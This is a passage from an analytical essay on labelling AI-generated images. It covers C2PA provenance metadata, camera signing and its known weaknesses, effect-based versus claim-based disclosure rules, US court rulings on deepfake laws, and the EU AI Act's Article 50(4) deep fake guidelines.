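The field that matters most for an origin-based rule is the digital source type, whose values come mainly from the IPTC, the news industry's standards body. C2PA attaches it to actions in the history, so one file can have several. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a guide for toolmakers, explains the values for AI content. Applied to pictures of a flooded street, the main ones are:

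| How the picture came about | Source type |
|---|---|
| A camera photographed a flooded street | Digital capture |
| A generator made the whole picture | Trained algorithmic media |
| AI added water to a photograph of a dry street | Composite with trained algorithmic media |
| A designer combined several elements, at least one of them AI-made | Composite synthetic |
| A person retouched any of these by hand | Human edits (for that step) |

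C2PA uses the third value for any picture that someone has augmented, corrected or enhanced with generative AI. A photograph of a real flood with a scratch repaired by AI could therefore have the same source type as a photograph of a dry street with a flood added by AI, and a platform that looked only at this field would treat them alike.

An editing program can use other fields in a C2PA record to mark which part of a picture the AI changed. If AI added water to a photograph of a dry street, the manifest could outline the water. A newspaper that displayed this outline could stop presenting the water as real and still offer the houses as a record. The Code of Practice encourages providers to record the kind of operation, such as the removal of an object, but does not require it.

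### The manifest of the flooded street

Suppose that the generator behind the original picture follows C2PA's guide. When it produces the file, it attaches a manifest with these contents:

- The action "created", with the date and time and the name and version of the generator.
- The source type "trained algorithmic media".
- If the company chooses, an "AI disclosure" assertion that gives the type and name of the model.
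- If the company chooses, the prompt, stored as an ingredient of the picture.
- The hash that ties the manifest to the file.
- The company's signature.

The news editor opens the file in a program that supports the standard, crops it to fit the page, evens out the colours and publishes it. The program adds a second manifest that lists the actions "opened", "cropped", "adjusted colour" and "published" and links to the first manifest. Anyone with a checking tool can see that the picture above the dated report came from an image generator. This is useful because the editor's caption doesn't mention it.

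The essayist might crop the same picture, adjust the colours and publish it too. The manifests of the essayist, the editor, the insurer and the satirist would then differ only in the times and the names of the programs. Software that read all four could identify every picture as made by AI, but not which one deceives people.

The prompt might offer a clue, for instance if the editor had typed the town's name and "news photo". But a prompt shows what somebody asked for, and an innocent person may ask for a picture in the style of a news photograph. Many companies will also leave prompts out for privacy.

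### No field for the record claim

A manifest would be more useful if it let the publisher state whether a picture is a record or an illustration, but C2PA's standard has no field for this. The standard assertions in version 2.3 include hashes, thumbnails, actions, ingredients, metadata, time-stamps, depth maps and fonts. The action "published" means only that someone released the file to a wider audience. Actions do have a field called "reason", but its standard values are all reasons for redacting information. The newer AI disclosure assertion describes the AI model.

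The omission fits C2PA's principles. Its specifications "SHOULD NOT provide value judgments" on whether provenance data is good or bad, and deal only with whether the assertions are well formed, belong to the file and have not been tampered with. C2PA also defines authenticity narrowly, as a set of facts about the content that software can verify as untampered. By that definition, the AI-made flood picture has authenticity if its manifest is intact. Under the European Commission's reading of the deep fake definition, the same picture in a news report would falsely appear authentic.

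A publisher could still add the information, because actions in a C2PA record can include a free-text description and companies may define their own fields. A newspaper could sign each picture at publication as "record" or "illustration". Reposters would then find it harder to claim they didn't know which it was, and a newspaper that had signed a generated picture as a record would find it hard to justify the label.

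Such a field could only be evidence, though, because readers of a news report don't inspect metadata. An editor who signed the image of the flooded street as "illustration" and then ran it above a report with today's date would still be presenting it as a photograph of the flood. If the law treated the field as decisive, publishers could use it as an excuse, which the reasonable-reading standard prevents.

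### Signing real photographs at capture

Some AI pictures will always lack marks, so some people propose signing genuine photographs instead, when the camera takes them. In C2PA's example, a camera or phone writes a manifest with details of the device, a thumbnail and the hashes, signs it, and embeds it in the picture. Leica released the first camera with this feature in 2023. The Content Authenticity Initiative supports the standard with free software, and its *Writing assertions and actions* has a sample entry for a Canon camera that includes the time of capture to the second.

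Labelling by origin helps in cases that disclosure rules for synthetic media cannot cover. If a phone had signed the Negros Oriental clip with a trusted time-stamp when it was filmed, anyone could have seen that it was nine months too old to show the flood in Batangas. A signature would also have helped rebut users who dismissed genuine footage of Alex Pretti as AI.

Cameras that sign pictures have a discouraging record, however. In 2010 the Russian security company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the secret keys from Canon cameras and could make Canon's own verification system accept doctored photographs. The same happened to Nikon's similar system a few months later.

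C2PA's revocable certificates are an improvement, but they do not prevent such failures. In September 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that Nikon's Z6III would sign pictures it had not taken. The camera's multiple exposure function could combine a new exposure with an image file already on the memory card, and the camera then signed the result. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. The weakness was in the camera rather than the standard. C2PA sets requirements for the tools that write and read manifests but does not determine how companies build them, so people who rely on a signature have to trust both the standard and the company's implementation of it.

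A simpler trick, which needs no flaw in the software, is to display the AI-made street on a good screen and photograph it. The camera did capture light from a real object, so "digital capture" is correct. If the generator's watermark survives, which is a goal of the Code of Practice, the resulting file will contain both a camera's signature and an AI mark, and someone will have to decide which to believe.

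It is also becoming harder to say what a camera captured. In 2023 a Reddit user blurred a picture of the Moon, showed it on a monitor and photographed it with a Samsung phone. The phone's software added lunar detail that the blurred picture did not contain. If a phone does this and signs the result as a capture, the record overstates how much of the picture came from the camera.

The more audiences expect a signature, the more suspicious an honest picture without one will look. Most photographs have no signature, and many people who record floods, riots and police violence have old phones or good reasons to hide where they were. C2PA encourages toolmakers to let people control what information goes into a manifest, but this doesn't help people whose pictures are unsigned.

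Even a valid signature covers only the picture. A photographer may sign a photograph of a street flooded by a burst water main, and an editor may print it as storm damage. The signature would be valid and the source type correct, but the claim that the photograph records storm damage would be false.

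## The case for judging by effect

An editor can obey every rule about origin and still mislead readers by printing a digitally signed photograph of a burst water main as storm damage. Because of cases like this, some critics would judge a picture only by whether it misleads people, regardless of its origin or whether anyone presents it as a record. They disagree about the remedy. Some want labels that warn viewers of misleading content. Others think the law of fraud, defamation and deceptive trade already covers the serious cases, and that new labelling duties would mostly burden honest speakers.

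### Labels that warn

Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish process-based labels from harm-based warnings (also called impact labels). Which is better depends on the purpose of labelling. If the aim is to tell people when they are looking at AI output, a harm-based warning is no use. If the aim is to stop people believing false things, a process-based label is badly targeted. It would go on the fake wave in Nepal and on an AI-made mountain in a holiday brochure, but not on the clip from Negros Oriental, which was genuine and misdated. A harm-based warning would go on the wave and the clip, but not on the mountain.

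The think tank Interface made a similar objection in June in its *Contribution to the European Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026). An AI label shows that AI generated something but not whether it is accurate, and a harmless picture gets the same label as a deepfake that could mislead. Interface was commenting on Article 50's rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI, but the point applies equally to pictures. It adds that disclosure does not make AI content less persuasive, a result that *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports for written messages. Interface still considers disclosure necessary but not sufficient for trust, and it wants the guidelines to state this.

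Germani (2026) argues in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that visible labels based on watermarks are misguided wherever the real concern is deception. A watermark encodes only which model produced the content. Turning it into a label reduces a complex creative process to a yes or no, stigmatises legitimate uses and encourages misplaced trust in unlabelled content. Germani proposes openness about the creative process, combined with teaching people to judge information, rather than warnings.

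The stigma affects what creators are willing to disclose. *Unspectacular Feed* includes interviews with a creator who used generative fill to fit magazine images to a page layout and did not disclose the edits. The creator regarded them as minor and feared that viewers would see an AI label, assume the whole post was AI-made and scroll past. A label's wording also affects how people interpret it. In an experiment summarised in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people took "deepfake" and "manipulated", but not "AI generated", to mean intentionally misleading. A law that prescribes the word "manipulated" therefore imposes something close to a warning, even if its drafters meant only to describe a technique.

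### Somebody has to decide what misleads

A publisher can truthfully label a picture "AI-generated" and keep it up, but hardly anyone will label their own post "misleading", because a publisher who believed that would take the post down or correct it. These warnings therefore have to come from someone else, such as a platform, a fact-checker or an official, who has to judge whether the content is true.

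It is sometimes easy to judge whether an image misleads. Gatlinburg had not flooded, so a warning on the picture of its submerged cars would have been clearly right. The AI image of Cebu is harder to judge because the city really was under water. Reasonable fact-checkers could disagree about whether an invented picture is misleading when the message attached to it is largely true. In the first hours of a disaster, the person deciding may not even know what happened.

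A mistaken warning is also more serious than a mistaken label about how an image was made. Meta was wrong to label genuine photographs "Made with AI," but labeling them "misleading" would have falsely accused honest witnesses of deceiving the public, possibly while the flood they had photographed was still rising.

Someone applying a claim-based rule to the Cebu picture needs to know that AI made it and that the post presents it as a photograph, but not how deep the water was. Having less to decide is an advantage over warnings, but the rule doesn't help people who believe a false caption under a real photograph.

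Private warnings avoid one difficulty, that of the state deciding what is true. On X, users write and rate corrections to each other's posts through Community Notes. Platforms are free to adopt such systems, and people who distrust one can ignore it. A law ordering platforms to attach warnings is much harder to justify, and American courts have already considered something similar.

### Relying on laws that already exist

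The other effect-based position relies on existing laws instead of labels. Suppose a fifth person posts the AI-made picture of the flooded street with an appeal for the victims and keeps the donations. That is fraud, and it would be fraud with a genuine photograph or no picture at all. If someone generates a video of the mayor taking a bribe from a drainage contractor and presents it as real, the mayor can sue for defamation. If the insurer's picture misleads buyers about its cover, advertising law applies, just as it did to the robot puppy. These laws don't depend on the technology used, and courts have spent a long time working out their limits.

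However, existing laws leave out many cases. The news editor who prints the AI picture above a true flood report has damaged nobody's reputation and taken nobody's money. The same is true of the person who posted the fake wave in Nepal, unless they profited from it. Victims who do have a case must find the author and pay a lawyer, usually long after the content has spread. Relying on existing law means accepting that most false records will have no legal consequences.

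Many American lawyers accept on principle that the law should judge lies by their effect. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours, in a case about a man who had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor. A majority of the justices agreed that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is a lie. The state usually has to show something more, such as a specific injury or a gain obtained by deceit. On this view, the gaps in fraud and defamation law are deliberate, and a disclosure rule that fills them needs special justification.

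### What the state can make people say

The First Amendment also limits laws that force people to speak, including laws that require labels. Two Supreme Court cases define those limits.

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might have to pay litigation costs. The Court allowed Ohio to require this disclosure. Advertisers have little constitutional interest in withholding facts about their own services, so a state may require them to disclose factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

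*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited this lenient test. California had ordered licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test because the notice described services that the state provided, and the subject was highly controversial. California also required unlicensed centres to state that they were not licensed medical facilities. The Court found that this requirement failed even under *Zauderer*, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice's required size and languages could have made it drown out a centre's two-word advertisement.

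A short AI notice on an advertisement that would otherwise mislead viewers resembles Ohio's requirement. Outside advertising, a disclosure rule generally has to pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way of serving it.

Companies have found it harder to resist rules requiring disclosures about their own products. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, a district court denied the AI company xAI an injunction against a California law that requires AI developers to disclose what is in their training data, and California is defending that decision on appeal.

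### California's election deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and signed two bills on election deepfakes on 17 September. Kohls sued the same day, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

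One of the laws, AB 2839, applied to people who post content. It covered audio and visual media that someone had intentionally created or modified digitally so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". These criteria nearly match the origin and presentation conditions of a claim-based rule, and they use the same reasonable-person standard. The law also required that the content be likely to have certain effects, such as harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or undermining confidence in an election result. California defended the law by arguing that it regulated only content presented as a record of real events.

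Judge John Mendez blocked the law provisionally in October 2024, finding in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that it did not use the least restrictive means available. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a final judgment of 29 August 2025, he held it unconstitutional. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections and mentioned the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters not to go to the polls. His objections were to the means:

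- **Selectivity.** The law applied only to certain political subjects and only to content that could do harm, so a flattering deepfake of a candidate was lawful. Candidates posting fakes of themselves and broadcasters could use a disclaimer, while most other people faced a ban.
- **Reach.** Almost anyone who received the content could sue, including over a repost. Unlike fraud, the law required no reliance or actual injury.
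- **Alternatives.** Privacy, copyright and defamation law already gave victims a remedy. California could have limited the law to false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or relied on fact-checking. The plaintiffs' expert cited Community Notes as a correction system that already works at scale.
- **Vagueness.** Whether a video harms a candidate's prospects depends on who watches it. The same fake speech on immigration might please a candidate's base and repel other voters.

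The law also exempted satire, but only if it carried a notice that the content had been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody. Mendez held that the notice requirement was compelled speech. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and text of the prescribed size would often have filled the whole screen.

The judgment makes the argument that existing law is enough a constitutional obstacle to new disclosure rules. If defamation suits and fact-checking count as less restrictive alternatives, a state has to prove that they don't work before it may require anything new. Opponents could raise the same objection to most disclosure rules for political speech.

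The companion law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content that users reported. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez struck it down that same August under Section 230, the federal statute that stops states from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. In the United States, then, a law ordering platforms to warn about misleading posts has to survive a Section 230 challenge before a court considers the First Amendment.

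California appealed in September 2025. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), filed in March for several plaintiffs, lists only questions about AB 2655, so the ruling on AB 2839 appears uncontested. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute still listed the case as open in August 2026. Mendez's order protects only the named plaintiffs.

Requiring a disclaimer instead of banning the content has not done better so far. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge found that a Montana law probably violates the First Amendment. The law required disclaimers on AI-made advertisements that campaigns run within 60 days of an election, if the content depicts a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. The judge barred Montana from enforcing it against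 a former state lawmaker and his political action committee. Like California's law, it mainly targeted negative content.

### Proportionality in Europe

Under European law, the EU may require labels, but the requirement must be necessary and proportionate because it restricts freedom of expression. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025) uses this principle to interpret Article 50 of the AI Act as depending on the content's effect. The paper appeared on the website of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, before the European Commission finalized its guidelines.

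Barata Mir argues that a deep fake's false appearance of authenticity matters legally only if it creates the risks named in the Act's preamble: misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. On this reading, Article 50 would not cover an artificial landscape with children running in it, dramatic clouds added to an advertising picture, or a new book shown against a generated background. Barata Mir also warns that too many labels will tire people until they ignore them all, and that viewers may read any label as a sign of bad intent, which could discredit activists who use synthetic images in their campaigns.

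A claim-based rule would exempt the same examples, but because nobody is presenting the landscape as a record of a real afternoon. The two approaches give different results if a local newspaper captions the generated landscape as a named park on Sunday. The claim-based rule would require a label, while Barata Mir's reading would probably require nothing, since no one is defrauded and it is doubtful that this is misinformation at scale.

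### Is a claim easier to defend than an origin?

A claim-based rule at first seems more vulnerable in an American court than an origin-based one, because officials have to look at what a publication says to know whether the rule applies. American law treats a rule as content-based if it depends on what the speech says, and Mendez objected that AB 2839 sorted speech by its "purported truth or falsity". An origin-based rule applies to any AI picture, whatever it shows.

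The legal advantage of an origin-based rule is smaller than it looks, because both rules force people to publish a statement. Mendez held, following earlier cases, that even a pure transparency requirement faces strict scrutiny if the speech is not commercial. Under strict scrutiny, a court asks how much speech the law burdens and for what benefit. An origin-based rule burdens essayists and satirists as well as hoaxers, while a claim-based rule leaves most illustration and satire alone.

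A claim-based rule also has a better justification than a general AI label. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), a federal appeals court blocked a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. The court held that consumer curiosity was not a strong enough interest to justify compelling even an accurate statement. Defenders of a general AI label would have to show that it does more than satisfy curiosity, while defenders of a claim-based rule can point to a false impression that the label corrects, as Ohio did in *Zauderer*.

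A claim-based rule still has two weaknesses. A court might ask why the state requires a label on an AI-generated flood but not on a misdated photograph of a real one, since Mendez objected to parts of AB 2839 for leaving out equally harmful content. And although the phrases he found vague concerned electoral harm, he also faulted California because its lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video. A claim-based rule would create similar uncertainty about satire that some viewers believe.

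A claim-based rule has a good chance of surviving a court challenge in American advertising law. It has a poor chance for election speech, though a better one than an origin-based rule with the same penalties. Letting speakers disclose in their own words and at a reasonable size would help. Kohls had already called his video a parody, and a rule that accepted that label would have given him much less to sue about.

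### Where effect and claim diverge

The two approaches give opposite answers for a genuine old photograph presented as current. A warning can identify exactly what is wrong, while a claim-based rule requires nothing because it covers only synthetic content. Lawmakers could extend the rule to all pictures and require every publisher to correct any false impression about what a picture records, but that would be a general ban on false captions, which in the United States would conflict with *Alvarez*. Fraud and defamation law usually don't help with such a photograph either, which leaves the warning as the only remedy.

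The answers reverse for a synthetic record of something that did happen. Suppose a candidate tells donors at a private dinner, with no camera in the room, that she would close the local hospital. A guest who heard her generates a video of her saying those words and posts it as a recording. AB 2839 would not have applied, because it covered only content that showed candidates doing or saying things they had not. The candidate could not win a defamation suit over a true report. A claim-based rule would require the guest to disclose that AI made the video.

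If the candidate denies the remark, voters have to weigh the guest's word against hers, and the video seems to settle the matter. An authority applying an effect-based rule could excuse the video only after establishing that she made the remark, which is the question voters are using the video to answer. The effect-based answer is more reasonable when nobody disputes the event, such as a flood that a whole town waded through. Even then, people elsewhere may use the picture to judge how deep the water was.

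## How Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act applies a claim test

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required professional users of AI to label deep fakes. Whether something is a deep fake depends partly on whether it "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", which is close to asking whether it makes a record claim. The European Commission interpreted this phrase at length in its guidelines of 20 July 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission wrote them to help national authorities apply it consistently.

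### The Commission's test for a deep fake

The Commission finds four criteria in the definition of a deep fake, and content must meet all of them. The content must closely resemble its subject, though it needn't be identical. The subject must be "existing". It must also be a person, object, place, entity or event, which excludes very little, since "entities" covers animals and "events" covers any realistic scene. The content must falsely appear authentic or truthful.

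The Commission reads "existing" to cover any subject that exists, can plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed, because an invented but believable person or event can deceive people just as well as a real one. This covers the AI-made flooded street, which a literal reading would leave out because there is no such street. Scenes that defy the laws of nature and have no potential to mislead, such as elephants driving cars, fall outside. The May 2026 draft had covered anything that "can exist or could have existed", according to a summary by the law firm Covington (2026). Adding "plausibly" in the final version excludes slightly more far-fetched scenes.

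False appearance is the criterion that resembles a claim test. The deployer has to consider the content as a whole, including its message, where it will appear, who is likely to see it there and what they expect. A photorealistic picture is more likely to be a deep fake, but neither photorealism nor the deployer's intention is decisive. An editor who thought everyone would recognise the flooded street as an illustration still has to label it if the foreseeable audience would take it for a photograph.

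The Commission's standard for deep fakes is stricter than the reasonable-reading standard that suits a claim-based rule. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a chatbot unless this is obvious, and the Commission judges what is obvious by what an average, reasonably well-informed person would notice. It rejects this approach for deep fakes. If the foreseeable audience includes children, elderly people or others with little experience of AI, content that falsely appears authentic or truthful to them may count as a deep fake. But the deployer doesn't have to consider everyone who might eventually see the content, so a company that publishes a video only for subscribers can judge it by what subscribers will believe.

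Whether an edit creates a deep fake can depend on where the picture appears. Removing a passer-by from the background of a picture is usually too minor to create one. But if a newspaper uses AI to change the background of a news photograph substantially, beyond normal editorial practice, the result may be a deep fake. A rule based on origin would give no grounds for treating the two pictures differently.

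Suppose the four publishers of the flooded-street picture each generated it themselves in the course of their work, which makes them all deployers. The news editor has to label the picture even if the town really flooded, because it would still pass for a photograph. The essayist probably doesn't have to, since adult readers will know the flood is imaginary, but the answer might change if the essay appeared in a magazine for young children. The insurer and the satirist are closer to examples the Commission discusses.

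### No label, or a less intrusive one

The Act treats fiction and art more leniently in two ways, which lead to different duties. Under the first, content that the audience doesn't expect to be authentic or truthful isn't a deep fake, so the deployer has no duty to label it. The Commission puts generated backgrounds and special effects in ordinary films in this group.

A deployer still has to disclose a deep fake that is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", but the disclosure only has to be placed so that it doesn't spoil the display or enjoyment of the work.

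The Commission's film examples suggest how something can be evidently fictional and also falsely appear authentic. A studio that replaces an actor with an AI-generated one, makes a living actor look younger or recreates a dead one has probably made a deep fake. Viewers know that the story is invented (what the film is "about", in Brick's terms), but they may still think that a person stood in front of the camera and gave that performance (what the film is "of").

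The satirist's post about the mayor's new swimming pool works in the same way, since people can get the joke and still believe the flood happened. If the satire is evident, the satirist must still disclose the AI picture but can do so discreetly. If the post looks like town news to some viewers, the lighter rule doesn't apply, because the Commission excludes content whose nature is "potentially unclear or ambiguous". Whether the satire is evident depends on the post's style, where it appears and what the audience expects there.

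The Commission's draft, as quoted by Covington, excluded deep fakes from the "evidently creative" category if they served "primarily an informative or commercial purpose". The final text excludes only those that are "exclusively" informative or commercial and recognisable as such, so an advertisement can sometimes qualify as evidently creative.

News and documentary makers gain less from the change, because the Commission says that when a deep fake is both informative and creative, the informative character always prevails and the full label is necessary. A director who adds a generated scene to a documentary and makes it look like grainy 1966 newsreel footage will usually need the full label. On documentaries, the Commission mostly agrees with Currie rather than Carroll, since it lists inauthentic representations of events in documentaries among the things likely to deceive an audience.

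### Glaciers, a sphinx, a car and a false archive

**Retreating glaciers.** The presenter of a science programme walks across a mountain region while an AI-altered background shows the glaciers shrinking from their historical to their present extent. The Commission says this isn't a deep fake. It doesn't explain why, but no camera could have filmed decades of melting behind a walking presenter, so viewers will take the animation as an illustration. A claim-based rule gives the same answer for the same reason. The order of the steps matters because the programme is informative, so an animation that counted as a deep fake would need the full label.

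The programme asserts that the glaciers retreated, so an animation that exaggerated the loss would mislead viewers about the facts. The Commission could then treat the animation as a deep fake, based on the word "truthful" in the definition. A claim-based rule would still not require disclosure, because nobody presented the animation as a recording.

An AI image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower isn't a deep fake, although the tower exists, because the scene is impossible and can't mislead anyone. A claim-based rule would also exclude the image, but on the ground that no reasonable person would rely on it, even if somebody captioned it "Paris this morning".

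An advertisement can show a real car against a generated background without a label, as long as it is unlikely to mislead people about the car's appearance, characteristics or use. Barata Mir had argued for the same result, using a book as the example. The result also fits the Supreme Court's view of mashed potatoes standing in for ice cream, since the scenery isn't offered as proof of anything. If the advertisement invited viewers to watch the car climb a generated steep, muddy track, the manufacturer would be in Colgate's position, because the scene would be offered as proof of what the car can do. The insurer's flooded street above the line "Would you be ready?" is also scenery and probably needs no label.

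An AI image of a product, in an advertisement or on the packaging, is a deep fake if it can mislead people about the real product, for instance by making it look better than it is. The First Circuit asked why a delicious-looking mock-up of ice cream didn't imply "This is our ice cream". On the Commission's reading, the mock-up does imply that. But a label is a poor remedy here, because shoppers who learn that AI made the picture may still expect the ice cream to be as rich as it looks. The ASA has made the same point about cosmetics. The Commission also notes that disclosure doesn't make misleading advertising lawful.

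A claim-based rule would be stricter than this example in one respect. Suppose an online shop generates a picture of a dress that is accurate in every detail and presents it as a photograph. The shop would have to disclose, because it is making a record claim. The Commission's example covers only pictures that can mislead people about the product. The Commission's broader definition of authenticity, which includes how the content was made, might also cover the dress, but the Commission doesn't discuss such a case.

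The Commission's last group of examples includes an AI-generated video of realistic Holocaust scenes shared on public social media. The Commission treats the video as a deep fake and denies it the lighter regime for art and fiction, so it needs the full label. The murders happened, so the problem is that the footage only looks like a real recording of them. Each clip exposed as fake could also help Holocaust deniers cast doubt on genuine film.

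If an uploader posts realistic scenes of a historical event without a caption, a broad claim-based rule would require disclosure because the scenes imply that they are archive film, while a strict one would require nothing. Article 50(4) is much closer to the broad version on this point.

The Commission gives other examples more briefly. The last column applies the broad version of a claim-based rule to the same content.

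| Commission's example | Article 50(4) | Claim-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI-altered image of two real footballers outside what looks like a stadium | Label | Depends on the caption and the page |
| Cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters discussing the news | Label | Disclose |
| Realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff | Label | Disclose, if staff would think the executive had recorded it |
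| Synthetic influencer testing a real product | Label | Disclose |
| Clearly humorous image of a politician in an invented scene | Discreet disclosure | No duty |
| Simulations of real people in a video game | Discreet disclosure | No duty |
| Mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement | No label | No duty |
| Cloned voices for an audiobook's characters, with no deception about the narrator | No label | No duty |

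The Commission gives no caption or setting for the image of the footballers, although its own test requires the deployer to consider both. The Commission seems to give heavy weight to resemblance to real people. A claim-based rule would depend on the caption and setting, because the image might be a fan's wallpaper or apparent evidence that a player is about to change clubs.

### Where a pure claim-based rule would differ

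The table shows the clearest difference for satire. A claim-based rule requires nothing once the audience understands that the picture is part of the joke, while the Act still requires a discreet notice on a satirical deep fake. The notice gives some protection to people who get the joke but don't realize the picture is fake. It also makes satirists add a notice for an audience that mostly doesn't need one, a requirement Judge Mendez found unconstitutional in California's law.

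The Act requires fewer people to disclose than a claim-based rule would. An editor who generates the picture of the flooded street and prints it as news is a deployer, but one who finds it on social media and prints it as news is not, and so has no duty under Article 50(4). The Commission only encourages such publishers to preserve existing marks and labels. Fox News did not make the videos of benefit recipients that it reported as real, so an EU outlet that made the same mistake would not have broken this rule. A claim-based rule would apply to both editors, provided they knew or ought to have known where the picture came from.

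The Act's starting date also depends on a picture's origin, because deployers don't need to label deep fakes they generated before 2 August 2026. An editor who generated the picture of the flooded street in July can print it above a report in December without a label, though it misleads readers just as much as one generated later would. For text, the Commission uses the date of publication instead.

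Article 50(4) requires the deployer of a deep fake to disclose that the content is artificially generated or manipulated. "Photo illustration", a common newsroom label, doesn't tell readers that. A claim-based rule would give publishers more choice of wording. An essayist could write "imagined view" and a documentary director "reconstruction", since either phrase makes clear that the content doesn't claim to record a real event.

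On one point, the Commission did not go as far towards an effect-based rule as Barata Mir had wanted. It says the law is meant to address risks such as fraud and misinformation at scale, but its test is only whether the content can mislead people about its authenticity or truthfulness. A local newspaper that captions a generated landscape as showing a named park on Sunday would therefore have to label it.

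### What the label looks like

The voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in June 2026, describes labels that deployers can use to comply. The main element is the acronym "AI" in capital letters. The Commission offers free icons that add the word "generated" or "modified", and a plain one to which deployers can attach further information. In user tests in several member states, people found the icons with a word clearer and easier to notice. The code encourages but doesn't require deployers to say what they changed, for example that AI altered a face. A newspaper that replaced only the sky in a photograph could say so and still present the rest as a record.

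Viewers must be able to see the label without clicking on anything. On a picture, it might be in the top right corner. On a video, it appears at the start, after advertising breaks and at regular intervals where possible, because people may join late or see only a clip. An audio deep fake begins with a spoken notice. The notice for the chief executive's avatar could appear in the company's own software if only employees will see the avatar.

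The code is more relaxed about artistic and satirical works. A cinema or gallery can disclose a deep fake on the ticket or in a leaflet, and a film distributor can do it in the description or the credits. The code also mentions end credits, which is odd because it requires disclosure by the time of first exposure. Flattery expected many viewers to miss notices like these, but that matters less when the audience already knows the work is fiction.

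According to the code, the label's purpose is to inform people about the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Article 50(4) thus combines a trigger that resembles a claim test with a label about how the content was made. The news editor has to label the flooded street because readers would take it for a record, but the icon is the same whether or not the town flooded.

### Text that a person has checked

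Article 50(4) also covers AI-written text that a deployer publishes to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. No label is required if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and it has been through human review or editorial control. For example, a weather institute that posts an AI-written storm warning must label it unless a responsible official has reviewed it.

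The Commission interprets this exemption narrowly. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge, examine the substance and at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. If an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories of the code need a policy that names the person responsible, but they don't have to document each review.

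There is no such exemption for pictures. If an AI system writes the report on the flooded town and makes the picture above it, and the editor checks both carefully, only the picture needs a label. The argument from borrowed evidence is one justification for this difference, because an editor who has checked the facts can vouch for a report, but an editor's approval cannot make a generated picture a trace of the scene.

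### Fines and enforcement

A deployer who breaks Article 50(4) risks the same fine as a provider who fails to add marks, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000. Intention doesn't affect whether something is a deep fake, but the authorities should consider whether the breach was deliberate or negligent when setting the fine.

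National market surveillance authorities, which also enforce product rules, do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office has a limited role, mainly where one company supplies both the model and the system built on it. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. Deployers who sign the code of practice can expect authorities to check mainly whether they follow it. Those who don't sign have to explain how their own measures comply and will probably face more requests for information.

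By early December 2026, four months after the duty began, no fine or formal decision under Article 50(4) appears to have become public. The Commission's examples have therefore not yet been tested in a case where a deployer disputes them.

### India's exemption for illustrative content

India's government amended its rules for online platforms on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, an explanation on the Indian public information site Vikaspedia, gives the definition of "synthetically generated information", which resembles the EU's definition of a deep fake. It covers sound and images that somebody has artificially made or altered so that they appear "real, authentic or true", and that depict a person or event in a way people are likely to find indistinguishable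 from reality. The Indian definition includes nothing equivalent to the Commission's factors of setting and audience expectations.

The legal publisher SCC Online (2026) summarises three exclusions from the rules: routine edits that don't distort the meaning, measures that only improve accessibility or quality, and the good-faith preparation of documents. The last includes "illustrative, hypothetical, draft, template-based or conceptual content". This appears to be the exemption for illustrative use that a claim-based rule would contain.

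The exemption is much narrower because it applies only within documents, presentations, PDF files, educational or training materials and research outputs, and only if the result isn't a false document or electronic record. A teacher can put the AI-made flooded street on a slide about climate change. The essayist might qualify if a published essay counts as a document, but the insurer's advertisement and the satirist's post don't obviously fit any item on the list. The exemption depends on the kind of file they use, whereas a claim-based rule would depend on what they use the picture to say.

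The boundary between synthetic and exempt content is unclear even for teaching material. *IT Act & Rules*, an unofficial guide, lists a realistic AI reconstruction of an event as synthetic content and educational material with illustrative content as exempt, so a realistic AI reconstruction of a battle in a history lesson fits both descriptions.

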